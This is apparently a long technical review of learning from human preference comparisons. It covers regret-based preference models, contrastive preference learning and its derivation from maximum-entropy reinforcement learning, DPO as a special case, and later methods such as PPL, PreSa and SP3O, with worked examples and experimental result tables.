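Some researchers now deliberately train models to learn advantages. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to write short computer programs with a simulated colleague. The chatbot had to ask the colleague, who knew exactly, what the program should do. It had up to ten rounds of conversation and earned a reward only if the finished program passed ten hidden tests.

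Zhou and colleagues paired conversations about the same task and treated the one with the higher reward as preferred. They then trained a second language model to score each turn, using the loss

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ sets the scale, and plus and minus mark the preferred and rejected conversations. $A_\theta$ is the learned advantage of reply $a_t$ after conversation $o_t$. The scoring model also takes as input $c$, a correct program that the chatbot never receives.

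To train the chatbot, the researchers sampled 16 replies at each turn and ranked them by this score. They paired preferred replies from the top half with rejected ones from the bottom half, then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. This amounts to favouring the reply with the highest advantage at each turn, as one should under the advantage reading.

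The trained chatbot solved 40.4% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.4% before training and 34.4% after DPO on whole conversations. The success rate was 31.2% when the scoring model could not see the correct program, so the method depended heavily on information that an ordinary rater may not have.

The comparisons alone don't prove that the learned scores are advantages. If the colleague's answers were predictable, the values of intermediate states would cancel over a complete conversation, and rewards would fit the comparisons just as well. But the scores helped pick good replies at individual turns, which is better evidence that they reflect later success. Because the scores are meant to measure $A^{\pi}$ for the old policy, choosing the highest-scoring reply should improve on that policy but may not give the best possible policy.

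### Scoring steps within a reply

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) apply advantages to the steps of a mathematical solution, rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct final answer. All the steps are in one reply, so no user responds between them.

The chance of success is not a good score by itself. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 60% to 55%, and another, in a different partial solution, raises it from 20% to 40%. A search that keeps the partial solution with the higher chance will keep the first, even though its latest step made success less likely. The steps' advantages are −0.05 and +0.20, so scoring by advantage favours the second step, which made progress.

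Setlur and colleagues measure progress by how often a separate model, the prover, can complete the solution. They argue that the prover should not be too capable. A very strong prover can solve the problem even after a pointless step, such as restating the question, so its advantages are close to zero almost everywhere. The optimal advantage has the same problem when wasted steps carry no penalty, as in the earlier maze.

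Combining these advantages with a reward for the final answer made reinforcement learning five to six times more data-efficient than using a reward model that scored only the final answer, and raised accuracy by more than 6%. The researchers estimated progress automatically by checking final answers, so the results are not evidence of what human raters prefer.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use the optimal advantage but treat a complete solution as one action. Before training, they sample eight solutions per problem from the original model to estimate the optimal value $V^*$. They then subtract this estimate from the reward for each new solution. Their optimal policy must also stay close to the original model, so a correct solution can have a positive advantage.

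On a set of competition problems, their largest model reached 76.2% accuracy after 11 hours of training, while PPO reached 74.4% after more than 20 hours. The method is faster because it estimates $V^*$ once instead of repeatedly estimating the value of a changing policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) extends the approach to solutions generated by an older version of the model.

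Other recent work combines the token and turn levels. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats whether a token or a turn should count as one action as a central question in training agents, and optimises both together. *VETTA* (2026) adds an advantage for the whole turn to one for each token. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) contrasts a separate advantage for each turn with a single number applied to all turns. These advantages compare actions with the current policy, and the algorithms calculate them from rewards, so they don't depend on how people compare replies.

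Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) take a view closer to that of Knox and colleagues in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Drawing on psychological research about how people imagine alternatives, they argue that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the model could have done instead. Their definition of regret, like the one in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, also counts the policy's later mistakes. They report consistent gains on mathematical problems and human preference datasets, but better training results don't show that chatbot raters judge this way.

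## How contrastive preference learning trains a policy directly from comparisons

If people judge by regret, an agent can act well by taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), which Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't learn a separate advantage function either. It adjusts the policy's action probabilities to fit people's choices, making the actions in preferred segments more probable relative to those in rejected ones. This works in a version of reinforcement learning where an action's optimal advantage follows directly from its probability under the best policy.

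### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

In an ordinary task, there is always an optimal policy that takes the same action every time it is in a given state. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

An action that the policy takes half the time gets a bonus of $0.69\alpha$, where the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts compared with the reward. An action that the policy always takes gets no bonus. The average bonus in a state is $\alpha$ times the entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, argue that an agent that learns every good way to do a task explores better,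 recovers better from disturbances and has a better starting point for learning more specific skills.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an action with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of −2, and the temperature is 1. Always taking the first action gives a total of 0. The best mixture takes the second action 12% of the time, which lowers the average reward by 0.24 but adds an average bonus of 0.37, for a total of 0.13.

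In longer tasks, $Q^*$ also includes the rewards and bonuses from later steps. The best policy then follows from two formulas:

$$V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha} \qquad\qquad \pi^*(a|s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha}$$

The first formula is a softened maximum. In the example, $V^*$ is $\log(e^0 + e^{-2}) = 0.13$, slightly above the better action's value of 0. With a temperature of 0.1, $V^*$ is almost exactly 0, and the agent hardly ever takes the worse action. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the formula approaches the ordinary maximum as the temperature approaches 0.

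Since $Q^* - V^*$ is the optimal advantage, taking the logarithm of the second formula gives

$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

The two actions in the example have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so their advantages are −0.13 and −2.13.

### From the preference model to the loss

The regret preference model scores each segment by its discounted sum of optimal advantages. Hejna and colleagues replace every advantage with $\alpha \log \pi$. For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$, the cross-entropy loss becomes

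$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)}}{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)} + e^{\sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)}}$$

The policy is the only unknown. With a temperature and discount factor of 1, a segment's score is the logarithm of the probability that the policy would take all of the segment's actions in the states shown. The predicted chance that a person prefers $\sigma^+$ is this probability for $\sigma^+$ divided by the sum of the probabilities for both segments.

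Suppose the policy gives the preferred segment a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.15. The predicted chance of the recorded choice is $0.30/0.45 = 0.67$, and the loss is 0.41. If training changes the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.10, the predicted chance rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. Comparisons the policy already predicts well influence training less, because the gradient on each action's log-probability is proportional to one minus the predicted chance.

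Hejna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms with a temperature of 0.1, no discounting and segments of 64 steps. At that temperature, the model predicts a choice with 90% confidence when the policy makes the preferred segment's actions on average about 1.4 times as probable as the rejected segment's. The arms' movements are continuous, so the policy outputs a target movement for each state, and the log-probability of the actual movement is minus its squared distance from that target. Training therefore moves the targets towards the movements in preferred segments and away from those in rejected ones.

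The method's name comes from contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to distinguish a positive example from negative ones. The method also works when people rank several segments. The loss then contrasts each segment with all those ranked below it.

### Why there is no reinforcement learning stage

In the usual pipeline, the fitted reward describes only single steps, so a reinforcement learning algorithm has to work out the long-term consequences of each action. If people judge by regret, they already take those consequences into account when they compare segments. CPL can therefore use ordinary supervised learning on recorded states and actions. It needs no simulator or transition probabilities, and the segments can come from any agent, including a poor one.

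CPL avoids two common problems in reinforcement learning. Some algorithms estimate how to improve a policy from sampled behaviour, and these estimates can vary widely between samples. Others build value estimates on other value estimates, which can make training unstable. It also avoids the main difficulty of Knox and colleagues' regret algorithm, which has to re-estimate the best possible values each time it adjusts the rewards.

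However, the judge has to do the planning that the algorithm leaves out. The method also gives designers no separate reward function to reuse if the task changes. In the earlier locked-door example, a CPL policy would keep trying the short door until the designers retrained it on new comparisons.

### Why the advantage function is harder to learn

Designers could instead train a neural network to output advantages and then turn it into a policy. Hejna and colleagues call this the naïve approach, because most functions that a network can output aren't the optimal advantages of any reward function. In the maximum-entropy setting, valid advantages must satisfy

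$$\sum_a e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} = 1$$

in every state, since each term is the probability of an action. The advantages −0.13 and −2.13 pass this test, because 0.88 and 0.12 add up to 1. If a network outputs 0.5 and −1.5 instead, the terms add up to 1.87. Comparisons between the two actions can't reveal the error, because the difference is 2 in both cases.

When there are only a few actions, designers can correct the scores by subtracting $\alpha \log \sum_a e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}$ from each score in a state, which turns the network into a policy. When actions are continuous, the sum becomes an integral over all possible actions, and Hejna and colleagues consider the condition intractable to enforce on a large network.

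A policy satisfies the condition automatically, because its probabilities must add up to 1. The same constraint also prevents the constant shift that could stop an agent from ever finishing its task. Adding 0.63 to both log-probabilities in the example would require probabilities of 1.65 and 0.22, which is impossible.

### What the guarantees assume

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the best maximum-entropy policy from unlimited comparisons. The proof is easiest to follow for segments with one action. At the lowest possible loss, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ predicts the true choice probability for every pair, so the difference between any two scores must be the same under $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The scores themselves can then differ only by a constant $c$:

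$$\alpha \log \hat\pi(a|s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s) + c$$

Every probability under $\hat\pi$ is then $e^{c/\alpha}$ times the corresponding probability under $\pi^*$. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so $c$ must be 0 and the policies are identical. For longer segments, the proof removes one action at a time in the same way.

The theorem assumes that the comparisons cover every possible pair of segments and that the network can represent any policy. It also assumes that people judge by maximum-entropy regret and that their errors follow the logistic formula exactly. The earlier theorem by Knox and colleagues assumes less about errors because it uses only the ranking of segments. CPL has no finite solution if one action always beats another, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio between their probabilities grows. The policy may still favour the right action, but its probabilities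 no longer show how much better that action is.

The learner must also know the person's discount factor. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation because people would find their discount factor hard to communicate. The temperature the learner assumes also affects the policy it learns. Suppose the best policy at temperature 1 takes one action four times as often as another. A learner that assumes a temperature of 0.5 needs a ratio of 16 to fit the same answers, so it ranks the two actions correctly but makes the policy too extreme.

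A second result, called consistency, applies to any amount of data. It states that the log-probabilities learned by CPL are always the optimal advantages for some reward function. To see why, take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability and use $\alpha \log \pi$ as the reward. Another policy $\pi'$ then has an average reward plus bonus in each state of

$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\big(\alpha \log \pi(a|s) - \alpha \log \pi'(a|s)\big)$$

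This is $-\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The product is 0 if the policies match and negative otherwise, so $\pi$ is the best policy for this reward.

Consistency doesn't show that CPL has learned what the person wants, because even an untrained policy with random probabilities is optimal for some reward function. Hejna and colleagues add that more comparisons can only improve the implicit estimate of the person's reward, but the proof of consistency doesn't establish this.

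*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* identifies all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal in this sense:

$$r(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + \beta(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\beta(s')]$$

Here $\beta$ can be any function of the state. The terms containing it are a form of potential shaping, so even a perfectly learned policy leaves the reward function ambiguous in the way described earlier for regret.

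### When many policies fit equally well

With limited data, very different policies can have the same loss. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a state with three actions, where people have compared only the first two and chosen each half the time. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two actions equal probabilities. Both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) therefore minimise the loss, although the second policy usually takes an action that nobody has judged.

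The constant shift now appears in the log-probabilities. Those of the first two actions are both 1.61 lower under the second policy, and the third action gains the probability they lose. Requiring probabilities to add up to 1 rules out such a shift only if the comparisons cover all the actions.

The number of possible state-action pairs usually far exceeds the number of comparisons. A grid with 100 cells and four actions per cell has 400 log-probabilities, and each comparison constrains only the difference between two sums of them. Fifty comparisons therefore leave the policy largely undetermined. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, but it isn't strictly convex, so many policies can share the lowest loss. Some of them may make a robot take unfamiliar actions that lead to states the data doesn't cover.

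*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a similar loss has a unique minimum when people compare actions taken from the same state. This result can hold only if the comparisons link all the actions, because the three-action example also compares actions from one state without having a unique minimum.

The loss can fall while the preferred segment becomes less probable. If the probabilities of the preferred and rejected segments drop from 0.30 and 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.05, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.22. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why this is common in language models. Designers often first train a model to imitate the preferred replies. Once the model matches how often those replies occur, any change to its probabilities must lower the replies' average log-probability. The researchers found the same pattern with CPL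 on a simulated robot task, where log-probabilities fell after initial imitation but rose without it.

### The bias term

To favour policies that stay close to the data, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{loss}_\lambda = -\log \frac{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)}}{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)} + e^{\lambda \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)}}$$

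The table shows the effect on two policies that the original loss can't distinguish, with a temperature and discount factor of 1.

| Probability of preferred segment | Probability of rejected segment | Loss without bias | Loss with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 1.36 |

Both segments are one-fifth as probable under the second policy. This lowers the preferred segment's score by 1.61 but the rejected segment's weighted score by only 0.80, so the predicted chance of the recorded choice falls. The bias therefore penalises a policy for moving probability from the recorded actions to others. With the bias, the average loss per comparison in the three-action example is 0.88 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

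Hejna and colleagues prove a related result for a single fixed policy. If two comparisons have the same loss without the bias, the one whose segments are more probable under that policy has the lower loss with the bias.

The bias also has drawbacks. If people choose the first action over the second in three out of four comparisons, the original loss gives those actions probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 when the third action has zero probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is lowest at about 0.77 and 0.23, so the policy no longer matches people's choices exactly. If the third action is actually the best, the bias makes the agent less likely to try it. Researchers who train agents from fixed datasets generally accept this caution, because the data provide no evidence that an unseen action is safe.

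Hejna and colleagues also tried adding a separate reward for imitating the data, and measuring each action's probability relative to a reference policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the version with a reference policy. Training the policy to imitate the data before using the comparisons helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The problem is less serious when an agent can collect new segments during training, and *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* left out the bias in that setting.

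### Direct preference optimisation as a special case

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language-model method mentioned earlier, is CPL with one-action segments that share a start and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$. With this penalty in place of the entropy bonus, the optimal advantage becomes $\alpha \log(\pi^*/\mu)$. If each reply ends the task, its advantage is also $r(s, a) - V^*(s)$, and $V^*(s)$ cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. The regret model then gives the same probabilities as a model based on reward alone, and the loss is

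$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\log \frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\mu(a^+|s)} - \log \frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\mu(a^-|s)}\right)}}$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derived this loss by assuming that people judge by reward, so the method's success in this setting is not evidence for either view.

Rafailov and colleagues later showed that the same loss works if each token counts as a separate action. The log-ratios for the tokens then form an optimal advantage function for some reward, even though people judge only complete replies. When they inserted a false salary and job title into a summary, both errors stood out in the trained model's token scores. The derivation requires both replies to start from the same prompt and run to the end, and regret and partial return agree under those conditions. CPL also allows segments that start in different states or stop partway through a task.

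### How maximum-entropy regret differs from ordinary regret

CPL uses maximum-entropy advantages, which differ slightly from the advantages that define ordinary regret. If two actions are equally good and all others are much worse, both have an ordinary advantage of 0. The best maximum-entropy policy takes each about half the time, so each has a CPL advantage of about $-\alpha \log 2$, or −0.69 at temperature $\alpha = 1$. With $k$ equally good actions, the advantage is about $-\alpha \log k$, so an action gets a lower score just because the agent had other good options.

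Suppose one clip shows a robot crossing an open floor for ten steps, with two equally good directions at each step. Another shows a robot taking ten steps along a corridor, with only one good direction at each step. Neither robot makes a mistake, so ordinary regret predicts that people choose each clip equally often. Maximum-entropy regret at temperature 1 scores the first clip 6.9 lower and predicts that people choose the corridor 99.9% of the time. At temperature 0.1, the predicted share is 67% for ten-step clips and 99% for 64-step clips.

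The penalty disappears when the clips show equally good routes from the same start to the same end. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor, which has one route, or across an open floor, where it chooses between two equally good directions three times, giving eight routes. The best maximum-entropy policy takes each of the nine routes with probability 1/9, so they all have the same score. The robot chooses the floor eight times as often as the corridor, which makes up for the lower probabilities of the later steps on the floor.

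When clips start in different places, there may be no policy that fits the answers of someone who judges by ordinary regret. Suppose a step back in the corridor has a regret of 2. The person is indifferent between a step forward in the corridor and either good step on the open floor. To match that indifference, the policy must give all three steps the same probability. This can be at most 0.5, because the two good steps on the open floor are alternatives in the same state. That leaves at least 0.5 for the step back, so the policy predicts that people prefer the step forward to the step back at most half the time. Under ordinary regret, they would prefer it 88% of the time.

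CPL has to compromise between such answers, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover this case. A lower temperature reduces the mismatch for short clips. The policies that Hejna and colleagues used for robot arms avoid part of the problem because they give the target movement the same score in every state. But they have only one target per state, so they can't represent two very different movements that are equally good.

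The human evidence doesn't show whether people penalise an agent for having several good options. The van in the delivery game often has two equally short routes, but Knox and colleagues used ordinary regret to predict people's choices and did not test the maximum-entropy version.

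## How contrastive preference learning performs and what later methods changed

In its first tests, on simulated robot arms, contrastive preference learning (CPL) usually outperformed a method that learns a reward function first. When other researchers ran the same tasks with noisier labels, CPL almost always did worse than that method. Later methods also train a policy directly from comparisons of segments, but they change the score or add other kinds of feedback.

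### Robot arms judged by a trained agent

Hejna and colleagues used six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and picking an object out of a bin. For each task they trained a policy partway, aiming for a success rate of about 50%, although the actual rates ranged from 16% to 60%. They recorded 2,500 attempts by each policy and cut 64-step segments from the recordings.

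The researchers calculated the preference labels for these segments instead of collecting them from people. They trained another agent until it always succeeded, used its value estimates to calculate regret, and labelled the segment with less regret as preferred. Because the labels followed the model that CPL assumes, the test shows whether CPL can learn from regret-based comparisons, but not whether people make them.

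Regret was hard to measure even with a fully trained agent. The researchers tried several formulas that are equivalent in theory but gave different results in practice. They chose the one whose results usually agreed best with the others. It uses the rewards in the segment and the values of the segment's first and last states.

The contrastive preference learning experiments used two kinds of dataset. The sparse one had 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs, so each segment appeared in one comparison. The dense one had 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, or about 3.1 million comparisons. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 8 to 14 hours to label the sparse set and more than 2,600 hours to label the dense one. A perfectly consistent judge could produce the same dense labels with roughly 25,000 answers by ranking the segments.

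The main comparison was with preference-based implicit Q-learning (P-IQL), which fits a reward function under the partial return assumption, then trains a policy on that reward using only recorded data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones. The researchers also tested PPO, which was trained for 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator, and a policy that imitated the attempts with the highest true reward.

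When the policies received numerical descriptions of the scene, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, and it did even better with dense ones. PPO did not consistently beat it, even with 25 times as much data as the dense set. When the policies received camera images instead, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks with sparse comparisons. With dense comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one.

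CPL also needed less computation than P-IQL. Training from images on one graphics card took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, and its networks had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. P-IQL has to learn a reward function and two value functions as well as a policy.

Part of CPL's lead may come from how the researchers tuned the methods. They chose the settings using 10,000 comparisons and kept them for larger sets. When they added comparisons between the same 5,000 segments, CPL improved on every task except sliding a plate, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. The researchers suspect that P-IQL's reward network no longer fitted the answers. On the door task, the network's loss was near zero with 2 comparisons per segment but 0.16 with 16.

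The reported success rates are also the peaks of averaged learning curves, which assumes that designers can stop training at about the right time. Hejna and colleagues chose this measure partly because supervised methods such as CPL easily overfit when trained for too long.

### Tests with human answers

Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons from the Preference Transformer work for two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker. The "medium-expert" recordings mix attempts by a mediocre policy and an expert one, while the "medium-replay" recordings come from the training of a mediocre policy. A score of 100 roughly matches an expert.

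| Robot and recordings | Human answers | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

CPL beat P-IQL on three of the four datasets but did much worse on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the answers in that dataset may not have followed regret closely, because the Preference Transformer's developers told them that a single user had given the answers by following rules planned in advance. This is plausible, but Hejna's team reports no test of whether regret or partial return predicted those answers better.

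CPL also needed more labels than these few answers provided. The researchers first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. Most of the labels CPL learned from were therefore predictions, so a poor predictor could also explain a poor result.

### Accounting for the policy that produced a segment

CPL's score depends only on the actions in a segment, not on which policy took them. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* argues that this can mislead the learner. Suppose a segment shows a robot arm reaching correctly for a cup, but the policy controlling the arm usually drops things. A judge who expects the cup to fall may reject the segment, and CPL would treat this as evidence against reaching for the cup.

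The proposed method, PPL, uses the second definition of regret described earlier, which also counts the policy's later mistakes. For a segment produced by policy $\pi$, each step has the score

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\left(\log \pi^*(a|s) - \bar{D}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s, a)\right)$$

The first term is CPL's score. The second, $\bar{D}$, is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences between $\pi$ and the best policy at all later steps. It is zero if $\pi$ is the best policy, in which case PPL and CPL agree.

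The earlier choice between rewards of 0 and −2 shows why a KL divergence measures how much later mistakes lower the total. At temperature 1, the best policy gets a total of 0.13, including the entropy bonus. A policy that flips a coin gets an average reward of −1 and a bonus of 0.69, for a total of −0.31. The difference of about 0.43 equals the KL divergence between the two policies. If the clumsy policy makes this choice once after the segment's action, that action's score falls by 0.43.

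Calculating $\bar{D}$ exactly would mean running the old policy again from every state in every segment. PPL instead uses the next $L$ steps of the recorded segment. For a preferred segment, it replaces the penalty at step $t$ with

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=t+1}^{t+L} \Big[\log \pi(a_k|s_k) - \log \hat\pi(a_k|s_k)\Big]$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy in training. Since the old policy's probabilities don't change during training, they only shift each comparison's score by a fixed amount. The approximation also gives actions late in a segment up to twice their usual weight, because they count once for themselves and again as the future of earlier actions.

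The researchers tested PPL on the same six tasks. One set of recordings came from Hejna and colleagues, and another mixed attempts by policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. A trained agent again labelled the pairs by regret. Unlike Hejna and colleagues, the researchers did not retrain this agent on the recordings, so they warn that their labels may be noisier. All the methods used the same labels. The table gives the average success rate over the six tasks, in percent.

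| Recordings and comparisons | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| Original, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Mixed policies, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL had the highest average in every row, but it did not lead on every task. With the original recordings and sparse comparisons, it succeeded at bin picking 87% of the time, compared with 72% for P-IQL and 27% for CPL. On the door task, P-IQL led with 59%, followed by PPL with 49% and CPL with 29%. PPL beat P-IQL in 14 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset.

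CPL beat P-IQL in only one of the 24 combinations, although it had won on most tasks in 2023. In 21 combinations it did worse than SFT, which ignores the rejected segments. Noisier labels may be one reason. Another may be that the researchers used complete recordings, whereas Hejna and colleagues had shortened theirs. CPL's success in 2023 seems to depend on details of the data, even when the judge follows regret.

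Designers often don't know which policy produced a recording. PPL can then assume that the policy always takes the recorded actions. This assumption lowered performance only slightly on the original recordings but substantially on the mixed ones. Knowing the actual policy therefore explains little of PPL's lead over CPL on the original recordings. The extra weight on later actions may matter more there.

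PPL can also collect new comparisons during training, when designers know the policy that produced each segment. In that setting it roughly matched PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward function, on five tasks with 8.8% as many parameters. The results were quite sensitive to which pairs were chosen for comparison.

Kim and colleagues adapt this score to language models, treating each reasoning step as an action. They measure the probability of a step relative to its probability under a reference model and keep the penalty for later mistakes. They object to a common way of labelling steps automatically, in which a model completes the solution many times and the share of correct answers becomes the step's reward. They argue that designers shouldn't treat this share as a reward for the step alone, because it depends on how well the model continues.

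### Adding safety labels

A robot can make fast progress by taking risks, and a single preference doesn't show whether the judge cared more about speed or safety. In PreSa, the method from *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (December 2025), people compare two segments by how well the agent does the task and separately label each segment as safe or unsafe.

PreSa uses the version of CPL's loss that includes a reference policy, and adds a constraint. It scores each segment by how much more probable its actions are under the new policy than under the reference policy, then compares this score with the average over all segments. The logistic function turns the difference into the probability that the segment is safe. A safe segment must score about 2.9 above the average to get a probability of 0.95, and an unsafe segment must score equally far below it to get 0.05.

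Training minimises the preference loss while requiring the average probability of the correct label to stay above a threshold, such as 0.95. If the average falls below the threshold, the algorithm gives the safety labels more weight.

PreSa stayed within the safety limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks with agents such as cars, drones and walking robots, compared with 12 for a method that learned separate models of reward and cost. The safer behaviour came with a lower average reward in all three groups of tasks (for example, 0.41 compared with 0.59 in the group with drones).

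A program labelled the preferences for these tasks by partial return, even though the method assumes regret. The researchers explain that they would have had to solve each task first to calculate advantages, and that advantages are a reshaped form of the reward that leads to the same best policy. That is true for an agent that maximises either one over its whole future, but partial return and regret can still rank short segments differently, as the two segments on the grid showed.

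The method still learned something useful from these labels. Policies trained with only the preference part of PreSa on eight of the tasks tended to get relatively high rewards. The comparisons mattered more for some tasks than others. Flipping 30% of them cut the reward from 0.54 to 0.18 for a drone flying in circles, but hardly changed it for a rolling ball (0.19 compared with 0.20).

The paper also reports a test with human labels on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. CPL learned from overall preferences that combined progress and safety, while the other methods received separate feedback on each. People then judged the driving without knowing which method had produced it. The task scores are relative to PreSa's.

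| Method | Task score, intersection | Task score, U-turn | Safe driving, intersection | Safe driving, U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward and cost models | 0.92 | 0.82 | 70% | 55% |
| CPL | 0.95 | 0.87 | 80% | 73% |
| PreSa | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87% | 83% |

CPL did better than the method with separate models, although CPL had no safety labels. But the two methods learned from different answers, and the evaluation used only 10 drives per method across three training runs. The test gives some support for using CPL with human answers, though it can't show that those answers followed regret.

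### Scoring what the current policy will do next

Assmus and colleagues introduced SP3O in August 2026. It uses the score described earlier, which adds a segment's rewards to the judge's estimate of what the policy shown would earn afterwards. They place this score between partial return and regret, because the judge looks ahead but does not need to know the best policy.

Suppose an agent on the grid currently takes twice as many steps as necessary. It starts five cells from the goal, and each step has a reward of −1. After two steps towards the goal, it will need another six, for a score of −8. After two steps away, it will need another 14, for a score of −16. The difference is 8 under SP3O's score, 4 under regret and 0 under partial return.

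SP3O collects new comparisons throughout training. The current policy produces trajectories, the algorithm cuts them into segments, and several judges compare each pair. The algorithm inverts the logistic formula to turn the share of votes into a difference in scores. If 45 of 50 judges prefer one segment, the estimated difference is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segment more probable, with larger changes for larger differences, and limits how much the policy can change in each update. It does not need a reward model or a value function.

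The score ignores the value of the start state, so one segment can score higher than another just because it began in a better state. This adds noise, but with enough random pairs it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction, because good and bad actions benefit equally from a better start. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with correct estimates, the average update from segments points in the same direction as one based on the agent's full return.

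Longer segments reduce the effect of the judges' mistakes about the future but give fewer segments for the same viewing time. For a segment of length $L$, a bound on the error has the form

$$C\sqrt{L/N} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps the judges watch and $\nu$ is their largest possible mistake about the future. The factor $C$ depends on the discount factor and on the probability with which the bound must hold. With a discount factor of 0.99, increasing $N$ from 5 to 50 reduces the weight on the judges' mistakes from 0.96 to 0.61 but makes the first term about three times as large. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best $N$ grew with the amount of feedback, as the bound predicts.

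The researchers compared SP3O with three methods that use complete trajectories. In each of three simulated robot tasks, at least one version of SP3O did best when the trajectories were longest. Programs acted as the judges, using the true reward and what the agent actually earned after each segment. They gave 50 answers per pair, which would be expensive to get from people.

All but one of the methods had the same viewing budget, but SP3O received more answers because it compared shorter segments. With trajectories of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, it received 20 times as many answers as methods that compared full trajectories. Its advantage may therefore come from the extra answers as well as from the way it uses them.

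Assmus and colleagues also trained a language model to write less toxic text, splitting its output into sentences and using an automatic toxicity classifier to compare them. SP3O did better than an online version of DPO and about as well as P3O, a related method that compares complete outputs. With longer outputs, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods reduced it more slowly. But the classifier rated each sentence separately, regardless of what might follow, so this test provides little evidence about whether judges look ahead. Neither experiment included CPL.

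### Whether regret explains the gains

None of these experiments changes the assumed score while keeping the rest of the training the same, so they don't show that the regret assumption itself helps.

In the 2023 robot-arm tests, CPL and P-IQL were trained on the same regret-based labels. P-IQL treats the advantages it learns from these labels as rewards, which does no harm if the advantages are exact. Hejna and colleagues even expected the labels to help P-IQL, because advantages are a heavily shaped reward. CPL's lead could therefore come from its simpler training. The results of *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* support this explanation, since P-IQL beat CPL there even though the labels again followed regret.

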